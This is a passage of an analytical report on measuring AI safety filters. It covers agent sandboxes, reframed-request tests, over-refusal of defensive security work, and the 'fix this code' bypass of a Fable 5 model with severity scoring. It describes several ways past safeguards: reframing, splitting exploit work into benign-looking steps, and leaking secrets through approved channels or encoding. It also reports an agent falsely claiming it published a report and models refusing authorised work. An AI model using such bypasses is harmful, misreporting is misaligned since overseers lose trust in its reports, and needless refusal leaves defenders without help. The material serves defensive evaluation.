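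| Controls | Harmful runs, first test | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful runs, larger test | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with delivery | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with delivery and a search for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

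The sandbox allowed no harm in 14 runs, but 14 runs are too few to show much about how often it fails. If it allowed harm in 19% of such runs, the chance of seeing none in 14 would still be about 5%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 19%. The 14 runs were also seven tasks done twice, and counting each task once raises that limit to about 35%. Half of the runs without controls did no harm, so the sandbox had fewer attacks to stop than 14 suggests. The attacks were written in advance, and nobody adapted them to get around the controls.

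How much useful work the sandbox blocks is just as hard to generalise. Both of its failures in the first test were on the same upload task, and in the larger test it failed every harmless task that needed the network and none of the others. An operator whose agent never uploads anything would lose no useful work.

The kinds of attack that succeeded are more informative than the number. Without controls, three runs sent a secret to an unauthorised address, two sent one to an approved address, and two changed protected files. With the guard, two attacks still succeeded, both using the approved address. The guard ignores framing altogether, but its definition of harm was narrow because its rule covered only a message's destination, even though the guard had access to the contents. Adding the sandbox didn't help, because the delivery service sent whatever the guard had approved.

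The search for secrets matched only complete lines from the file, so in the larger test it missed a secret value that the agent sent without its preceding label. In a separate test, encoded secrets also got through.

Singh and Srinivasa then took the opposite approach, listing the only messages the agent could send. This stopped both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because the agent wrote a line break differently from the list. A version that accepted either form of line break delivered the reports and still stopped the attacks. Each result is based on two runs per task. After each of the four refusals under the strict version, the agent claimed it had published the report, so an operator should check what arrived.

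The office administrator can use the same approach where an answer has a fixed form. For example, she could limit a reply to the technician to one number and a unit, which leaves no room for a file name. But most of the assistant's answers are ordinary prose, and for those she still needs a classifier that applies the definition.

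## Measuring misses and false alarms

The office administrator reruns her ten test requests after every edit to the rule. These are enough to check an edit, but too few to measure how often the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. She needs a much larger set, built so that good results on ordinary requests can't hide bad results on reframed ones.

### Testing with matched pairs

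The matched pairs used to train a classifier also make a good test. If the filter blocks a plain request and allows a reframed version with the same goal, the framing is the likely cause. The administrator could build her test set like this:

1. She writes 50 harmful goals, such as finding out why a colleague is away, and 50 harmless ones on the same subjects, such as finding out who is free on Tuesday.
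2. She states each goal plainly and then in each of the six framings described earlier, which makes 700 requests.
3. A colleague checks that each reframed request still has its original goal.
4. She sends all 700 to the filter and counts the misses and false alarms separately for each framing.

The third step matters because rewriting a harmful request can make it harmless, as happened with most of the hints in the video-generation study. The administrator can check for this by turning the filter off, giving the assistant invented medical files, and reading its answers.

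Suppose these are the results for the 50 harmful goals in one framing:

| | Reframed version blocked | Reframed version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version blocked** | 29 | 19 |
| **Plain version allowed** | 1 | 1 |

The filter catches 96% of the plain requests and 60% of the reframed ones. Only the 20 pairs in which it caught one version and missed the other provide evidence about the effect of the framing. If the framing made no difference, the filter would be equally likely to miss either version in each of those pairs, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 1 would happen about once in 25,000 tests. A split of 6 to 3 would be very weak evidence of an effect, since chance alone produces one at least that uneven about half the time.

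### Keeping some framings out of training

If the administrator trains a classifier on all six framings and tests it on the same six, she learns how well it handles framings it was trained on, but someone will eventually think of a seventh. To estimate how well the classifier would handle a new framing, she can train six versions, each with a different framing left out, and test each version on the framing it lacked. The classifier she puts into use can still be trained on all six.

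Splitting the requests at random doesn't work as well, because examples of every framing end up in both the training set and the test set. Bhatti and Vaddina measured a similar effect in *False Floors* (October 2026), a study of safety routers, which choose a model to answer each request. Part of the study compared two ways of choosing a single model for all requests: picking the one that did best on the training requests, or picking the one that, in hindsight, did best on the test requests.

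The study tested 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. With a random split, the model chosen in advance gave harmful answers about 3 percentage points more often than the model chosen with hindsight. When the study held out whole categories of harm, the model chosen with hindsight never gave a harmful answer, while the model chosen in advance gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the requests.

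The study held out kinds of harm rather than framings, and the difference between the held-out test and a random split was large on only one of the seven collections of requests. A held-out test won't always give a worse result than a random split, but running both takes little effort.

An administrator who tries ten thresholds on one test set and reports the best result is also choosing with hindsight. She should choose the threshold using one set of requests and report the results on another.

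### A filter with a million requests a day

Suppose the office assistant serves many employers and receives 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these, 200 are harmful, and 20 of the 200 use a harmless-looking framing. The filter catches 98% of the plain harmful requests and 22% of the reframed ones, and it blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Its maker is considering a stricter threshold that would catch 60% of the reframed requests but block 2% of harmless ones. Assume the catch rate for plain harmful requests stays the same.

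| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught, of 180 | 176.4 | 176.4 |
| Reframed harmful requests caught, of 20 | 4.4 | 12 |
| Share of all harmful requests caught | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 3.5% | 0.9% |

At the current threshold, the filter catches 90.4% of harmful requests overall but misses almost four in five reframed ones. Reframed requests make up a tenth of the harmful requests and 81% of the misses.

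The overall rate also depends on how many people use the framing. If half of the harmful requests were reframed, the same filter would catch only 60% of all harmful requests. Reporting the rate for each framing lets readers recalculate the overall rate for any mix of requests.

The stricter threshold catches about 7.6 more harmful requests a day and causes about 15,000 more false alarms, or nearly 2,000 for each additional catch. That may be worthwhile to catch requests for help with a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for requests involving a colleague's sick note.

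The company couldn't get these figures by reading a sample of its traffic, because 1,000 randomly chosen requests that the filter allowed would contain on average 0.02 harmful ones. It therefore has to measure misses on a test set, although ordinary traffic is good for measuring false alarms.

Tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 show why it matters to report results separately for each way of framing a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's cybersecurity classifiers got the highest possible score for flagging harmful examples in the company's own tests. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, then spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to produce working attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. But in 10 sessions, the testers split the work into requests that looked defensive or educational, and Anthropic's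 policy allowed each one.

Six of those sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one by using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to produce comparable results alone, which would make these misses fairly harmless, but it doesn't report testing this.

### How many tests are enough

The sandbox's 14 runs without harm were too few to show much, and the same kind of calculation gives the number of tests a filter needs. If a filter misses 1% of reframed requests, the chance that it catches all of n independent test requests is

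0.99ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent tests is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. After about 300 tests without a miss, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. More generally, n tests without a miss put the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n. If there is one miss, the tester needs 473 tests in total to conclude that the rate is below 1%.

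The administrator would need 299 harmful requests for each framing, or about 1,800 for all six. Her set has only 50 for each, so even a perfect score couldn't rule out a miss rate of about 6%. A good filter may also fail the larger test, because one that misses one request in 200 has only a 22% chance of catching all 299.

Results between the extremes are uncertain too. If a filter catches 22 of 100 reframed requests, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%.

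These calculations require tests that are independent of each other. In one part of their study, Bhatti and Vaddina examined four policies meant to stop an agent from obeying malicious instructions hidden in its materials. One required the user's confirmation, for example, and another denied the agent network access. Under each policy, the judge recorded no successful attacks in 130 episodes. That gives an upper limit of 2.8% on the success rate. (The 3/n rule gives 2.3%, because it allows a 5% chance of error on the upper side and Bhatti and Vaddina allowed 2.5%.)

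The 130 episodes came from only 30 numbered reruns, and episodes from the same rerun may have turned out alike for the same reason. A standard formula gives the number of independent tests that a related set is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of episodes in each rerun, about 4.3, and ρ measures how similar the results within a rerun are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 130 episodes are equivalent to about 49 independent ones and the limit rises to 7.3%; if ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 30 and it rises to 11.6%. Testing four policies doesn't add independent episodes, because all four used the same ones.

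As in the sandbox test, some attacks might have failed without any defence. When Bhatti and Vaddina matched the episodes with undefended runs that had the same model, attack and settings, only 10 were informative. No attack succeeded in those 10, which gives an upper limit of 30.8% on the attack success rate.

Even those 10 may not show that the policies worked. The released data included no software to enforce the policies, and no episode showed any sign that something had mechanically blocked the agent. The agent may have recognised the attacks and declined. A tester should therefore record which part of the system stopped each request.

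The administrator's test set could have the same weakness. If she wrote 300 requests by rewording ten goals 30 times each, she would have far fewer than 300 independent tests, so adding new goals would improve the set more than adding new wordings.

### When a model grades the answers

Testers can easily record a filter's verdicts, but they also need to judge whether the answers it let through were harmful. They usually use a language model for this, and its mistakes affect the results.

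Suppose the grader recognises a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The true share of harmful answers is then

(measured share − f) / (s − f)

If a grader flags 5% of all answers, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, then about 2.6% of the answers are actually harmful and more than half of the flags are mistakes. When harmful answers are rare, even a low error rate on harmless answers can produce more false alarms than there are harmful answers.

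Results of zero have the opposite problem, because a grader that misses harm can produce them. Nobody measured what share of successful attacks the grader missed in the 130 episodes. If it missed 30%, the limit would rise from 2.8% to 4%, even assuming the episodes were independent.

The grader in that study was also one of the models under test. It recorded successful attacks in 26.3% of its own runs and 57.5% of the other four models' runs. Either it was the safest of the five or it graded itself leniently, and Bhatti and Vaddina point out that the data can't show which. Using a different model as the grader would avoid self-grading, though two models may share blind spots.

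The best check is to have people grade a random sample of answers without seeing the model's grades. The sample should include many answers that the model rated harmless, because any harm it missed will be among them.

### The safety margin

Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

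The margin helps against reframing when the framing only makes a request look less harmful. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A plain request for an attack scores 0.9, but reframing it lowers the score to 0.4, so it gets through. With a margin that lowers the threshold to 0.3, the classifier blocks the reframed request, but it also blocks an innocent debugging request that scores 0.35.

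A margin does little when the classifier's definition of harm doesn't cover the request. Under the administrator's old rule about contents, the request for file names might have scored 0.02, which is too low for any usable threshold to block.

Anthropic made the margin for Claude Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A miss could therefore do unusual damage. Anthropic expected the extra false alarms to frustrate users, but accepted them to make the model's other abilities widely available. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly.

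A safety margin, which has the classifier block some probably harmless requests, makes both misses and false alarms harder to count. If a jailbreak gets one of these requests through, the classifier has failed at its task, but little harm results. Testers should count such failures separately from misses that enable real harm.

False alarms are also defined inconsistently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* counts deliberate blocks of harmless requests as false positives, but its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as blocks of uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under the second definition, a company could reduce its false alarms by declaring that it meant to block more, so a reader comparing two rates needs to know which definition each uses.

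### Fewer interventions in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and announced a 60% reduction in false alarms from its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, the figure refers to the average number of interventions per session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Anthropic attributed part of the reduction to a rule change that lets people use Fable 5.1 to discover vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The system card specifies that users may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

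Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed to the 60% drop in interventions, and the drop is hard to interpret without that split. Suppose there were 100 interventions before the changes and 40 afterwards. If 50 of the original 100 concerned searches that the new rule allows, interventions on everything else fell from 50 to 40, or by 20%. If only 10 did, the rest fell from 90 to 40, or by 56%.

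Some evidence suggests that the classifier itself improved. Anthropic had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions from users of earlier models, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did. Anthropic's policy had always classed this kind of work as benign. Fable 5.1 still blocked more of it than Claude Opus 5 did, partly because Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the more capable model.

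Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 triggered about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three products. If this cybersecurity reduction and the earlier one applied to the same count, only 16 of every 100 original interventions would remain, but the earlier figure covers Claude Code alone.

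Anthropic describes the safeguards in Fable 5.2 as equally robust. As with Anthropic's rewritten biology rules, a lower number of blocks can't confirm this.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal, in which a model or filter turns down harmless requests, gets less attention than misses do. In their study of security work, Campbell, Kale and colleagues note that the well-known benchmark HarmBench measures only whether models help with harm. They list some exceptions, including OR-Bench, which focuses on over-refusal, and FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark that measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks.

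Anthropic measures both with large sets of harmful and harmless requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. These are the results from the Fable 5.1 system card, with the models used directly and through the Claude.ai website, where they also receive the site's standing instructions:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, direct | Same, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, direct | Same, Claude.ai |
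|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The website's instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The trade-off looks good for Fable 5.1, whose rate of unsafe responses fell by almost five percentage points while its rate of refusing harmless requests rose by a third of a point.

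However, Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers used in the finished product. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests in the tests, but it launched with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. Users interact with the whole system, so an operator should measure false alarms with every filter switched on.

One way to measure false alarms is to give the same ordinary work to a model with and without its filter. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes the difference to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The share of interrupted tasks may be higher than 5.1%, because blocked requests go to an older model, which can presumably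 complete some of them.

The average also hides differences between users, as it did for chemistry questions. Anthropic said that Fable 5 switched to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, and The Hacker News notes that this figure includes correct blocks. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and forensics. Both accounts can be true, because if one session in 50 involved security work and the filter interrupted every one, that would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

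### The burden on defenders

Security workers complain that strict filters hinder them more than they hinder attackers. The most detailed evidence comes from Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the work was authorised and defensive, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

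Refusals were most common for some of the most useful tasks:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Students wrote the prompts for different purposes during a competition, so the two groups aren't matched pairs, though Campbell and colleagues call them semantically equivalent. Someone who types "payload" is probably doing something closer to an attack.

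Surprisingly, the models refused prompts that mentioned authorisation more often than those that didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). Such a prompt might say, for instance, that the user was on the defending team. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This comes closer to a matched-pair test, but they describe rewording only prompts that a model had already refused. Retesting only those prompts can't raise the refusal rate, and the models might have answered some of them on a second try without any change. Sending them again unchanged would have shown how many.

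The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation. But the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so the rate could easily be due to chance.

The finding about authorisation seems to conflict with the hackers' logs from 2026, in which claiming to own a system was often enough to get help. The models may explain the difference, since the competition study tested much older ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A tester should add such claims to both harmful and harmless requests, because a model could wrongly help with the harmful ones or wrongly refuse the harmless ones.

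Campbell and colleagues argue that the burden falls on defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders in organisations have to use approved ones. A person can reword a refused request, but an automated agent defending a network might fail at a step and still report the job as complete.

In *The safety penalty*, a post on Cisco Talos' blog, Bianco (2026) also complains that every refusal delays defenders during an incident, while attackers can download capable models that rarely refuse or strip the safety training out of others. Bianco also thinks that freely available models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders get less and less in return for accepting the restrictions. He advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

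There is a tension in this argument. If the unrestricted models are nearly as good, defenders can use them too, and the filters mainly cause them the trouble of switching. But the filters deny attackers something valuable if the restricted models are much better. Bianco answers the first point by saying that most organisations lack the expertise to switch models in the middle of a crisis. This is a real burden, but a company can reduce it by preparing in advance. The second point depends on the size of the gap between the models, which changes with every release.

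Anthropic responds by keeping the public filter strict and relaxing it for people it has checked. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's Cyber Verification Program, which gives accepted organisations reduced safeguards for work on systems they are authorised to protect. Anthropic has been extending the program from its Opus and Sonnet models to Mythos. Businesses outside the program can use Claude Security, which scans their code with Mythos and suggests repairs.

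Like checking the office's staff list, this doesn't depend on what a user claims in a prompt. The program helps established organisations most. A student team or a volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder to qualify, and an organisation that applies only after an attack has begun will have to use the public filter while it waits.

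## Responding to a reported bypass, with the “fix this code” case

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had to decide how serious a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 was, but they had no agreed method for judging it. The disputed request was "fix this code," and programmers type similar requests every day.

### The report and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

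Researchers at Amazon then tested Fable 5 on insecure code. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed public account of their findings. In it, the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, describes the researchers' report, which Anthropic had asked her to read. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, the researchers turned its output into scripts that test the patches.

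Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability, while Moussouris mentions only test scripts. They may be describing the same code.

The findings reached the White House partly through a phone call with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). It isn't clear when Amazon first told Anthropic. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

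The government let Mythos 5 return to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier.

### Three views of the same findings

The government gave national security as its reason. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. This was a reasonable worry on 12 June. An attacker could paste in someone else's code, ask for a fix and read the patch to find the vulnerability. Officials also knew that Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards, and that a very simple request had bypassed those safeguards within days of release.

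Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case that let people into the company's safety margin but no further. To support this, Anthropic gave the same code to other models, and several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

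That is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had tried it only on vulnerabilities that were already public or that they had planted themselves. A model may remember the public ones from its training data. The more important question is whether asking for a fix would also make Fable 5 reveal a flaw that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such ability, but its announcement doesn't describe a test for this. One could test it by collecting code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, and then asking Fable 5 to fix that code.

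Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied there had been a bypass. In her view, defenders rely on models to repair faulty code, explain the importance of each repair and produce tests that show whether it worked. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence, and that foreign and freely available models would match it within months.

Moussouris had seen the same problem in export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export agreement, added controls on "intrusion software" in wording so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text before winning exemptions for defensive work.

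About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Most of the signatories can't have read Amazon's report, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. So the letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what the technique could do.

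### Whether the definition was too narrow, too broad or unclear

Both requests concern the same code, and a model has to find the same faults to answer either. A filter that blocks one and allows the other is responding more to the requested operation, "review" or "fix", than to what the user would learn. The inconsistency doesn't show which decision was wrong.

Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity use help here, although the company published them only in July, and the classifier may have followed somewhat different rules in June. Applying them by hand gives this:

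| Request or result | Category | Intended treatment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code for security issues | Low-risk, if other models can find the same ones | Allow many, block a large fraction | Refused |
| Fix the same code | Benign, if the vulnerabilities are simple or already identified | Allow | Allowed |
| Code that demonstrates an exploit | High-risk, if it counts as exploit development | Block | Produced in one case |

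On this reading, the definition was deliberately too broad in the first row, and the refusal was a false alarm that Anthropic had chosen to accept.

The second row went roughly as intended, but "already identified" is unclear. The vulnerabilities in the open-source code were on public lists, though the researchers hadn't pointed them out to the model. A reader could fairly say that the vulnerabilities were already identified or that the model had to identify them itself.

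Only the third row might be a real miss, and the definition it depends on is unclear in a way that affects ordinary work. A programmer who fixes a security hole often writes a test that sends the program the input that used to break it and checks that it no longer does harm. Run on an unfixed copy, the same test demonstrates the exploit. Anthropic's lists don't mention such tests. One possible rule would allow tests that only show whether the hole is still there, and block code that also does something useful to an intruder.

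The definition seems to have been more unclear than narrow. It would have been too narrow if Anthropic had wanted to stop all searching for vulnerabilities, but it didn't. In September, Anthropic allowed users of Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so that model should usually answer the review request that Fable 5 refused in June. This doesn't prove the refusal was a mistake, since by September other models had also improved and an attacker had less to gain.

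### The repair and the 99% figure

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reported. Neither Anthropic nor the article gives a rate for these blocked harmless requests.

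If a fix means blocking the technique, Moussouris was therefore wrong that no fix was possible, but she was right about how blocking it would affect defenders.

When the classifier blocks a request after the repair, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. An attacker with the code from Amazon's report might therefore lose very little. The block mainly matters for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and nobody had reported any flaws of that kind.

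The 99% block rate for one technique is also weak evidence about similar techniques. Many routine programming tasks require a model to find security faults, and a classifier could learn to block "fix" without learning what the blocked requests have in common. If the filter blocks one framing 99% of the time and another 60% of the time, an attacker who tries both will soon settle on the second. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tested or how much they varied.

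Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Some later accounts go further, such as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, which says CAISI verified the 99% figure. Anthropic doesn't claim this in its announcement.

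An outside test in July offers some reassurance about serious attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. But resisting in one test doesn't mean a model can't be jailbroken. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), the latter of whom runs FAR.AI, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The test also used openly harmful goals, so it doesn't measure how a filter treats requests for ordinary repairs.

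### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the trouble in June came from the lack of a shared measure of jailbreak severity. Amazon had a bypass that worked and Anthropic had a list of weaker models that could do the same things, but the government couldn't tell from either whether to act. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

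The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A textbook example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

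This is how "fix this code" might score:

| Axis | What it measures | Likely score | Judgement call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero | Whether to score what the researchers found or what the technique could find |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types it works on | Low to middling | Whether finding several kinds of flaw counts as one task or many |
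| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs once he knows the technique | Middling to high | How much the manual steps after the request matter |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Full | Whether it was already obvious before the press described it |

With a capability gain of zero, the result is CJS-0 and the other three rows don't count. This rule makes sense because a well-known trick that anyone can use isn't dangerous if it only produces what a free tool would.

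But the rule depends heavily on one judgement. If an assessor thought the technique would sometimes reveal a flaw other models miss, and gave it one point for capability gain, the points from the other three axes would also count, and at least one of those scores is already at the maximum. A small disagreement about capability gain could then move the rating by more than one level. Anyone who reports a CJS-0 should therefore say which tools they compared the model with, and on what code.

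The draft also lists the lack of a near-term fix from the developer as one reason to raise a rating. Moussouris's argument that the behaviour can't be fixed would then support a higher rating, which she surely didn't intend. This reason should probably apply only when the capability gain is above zero, because the lack of a fix doesn't make a harmless behaviour harmful.

A CJS-0 finding would hardly have justified a new classifier that interrupts ordinary programming. Anthropic says it developed the repair in response to the reported bypass, working closely with the government. Getting the export controls lifted was probably a stronger reason for the repair than the severity of the finding.

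Scores also go out of date. They fall as other tools catch up, as in the Log4Shell example. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the same trend for cyber capabilities in general. A score can also rise if a developer puts a stronger model behind the same filter, because a technique that used to reveal only easy flaws may start to reveal hard ones.

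### Criticism of the scale and a later proposal

The draft borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns that CVSS misled people for years because it scores a flaw without considering where it is. Organisations hurried to repair high-scoring flaws that no attacker was using or could reach. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a system that considers such facts.

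The CJS scale has a similar gap, because a jailbreak gets the same score whether the model answers customers' questions or has unsupervised access to a company's live systems. Each company would have to adjust the score for how it uses the model, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, since most never did with CVSS.

A second criticism is that developers score jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but point out that developers have reason to understate these jailbreaks. In the "fix this code" case, the decisive score of zero is based on Anthropic's own tests. This conflict of interest is easier to address than most, because the other models are widely available and an outsider with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison in a few days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want independent experts to hear appeals and developers to publish how often they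 overrule those experts.

Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent body run the scale, and suggests OWASP, which is known for its lists of software security risks. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System that also covers problems like poisoned training data. The author discloses being a founding member of that project.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among the system's criteria, which are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its system is more likely to become a common standard than one company's draft, though developers would still be grading themselves.

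### Getting people to report bypasses

A scale is only useful once someone reports a bypass, and the person who finds one may not know where to send it. Anthropic's ordinary security programme covers faults in its infrastructure and code, and Anthropic asks anyone with a jailbreak to use a separate email address. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts jailbreak reports all year from admitted researchers, who get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the current classifiers. After the events of June, Anthropic added a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website that handles such reports.

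The newest channel is the most open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that anyone can submit to it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. It offers no reward, whereas the bounty programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks pay participants but forbid them to disclose their findings without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that public pressure explains the difference better than risk does, and the timing suggests they are right.

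Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Bounties also tend to reward universal jailbreaks, which makes them less useful for finding bypasses that exploit narrow definitions. "Fix this code" works on only one kind of request and looks like normal use, so someone seeking a reward would have little reason to notice or report it. An operator who wants reports of such framings has to state that they qualify. Paying by severity would help too, because a flat fee encourages people to submit dozens of trivial rewordings.

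Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The person who found the bypass would stay silent for a limited period and could then publish. They base the proposal on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

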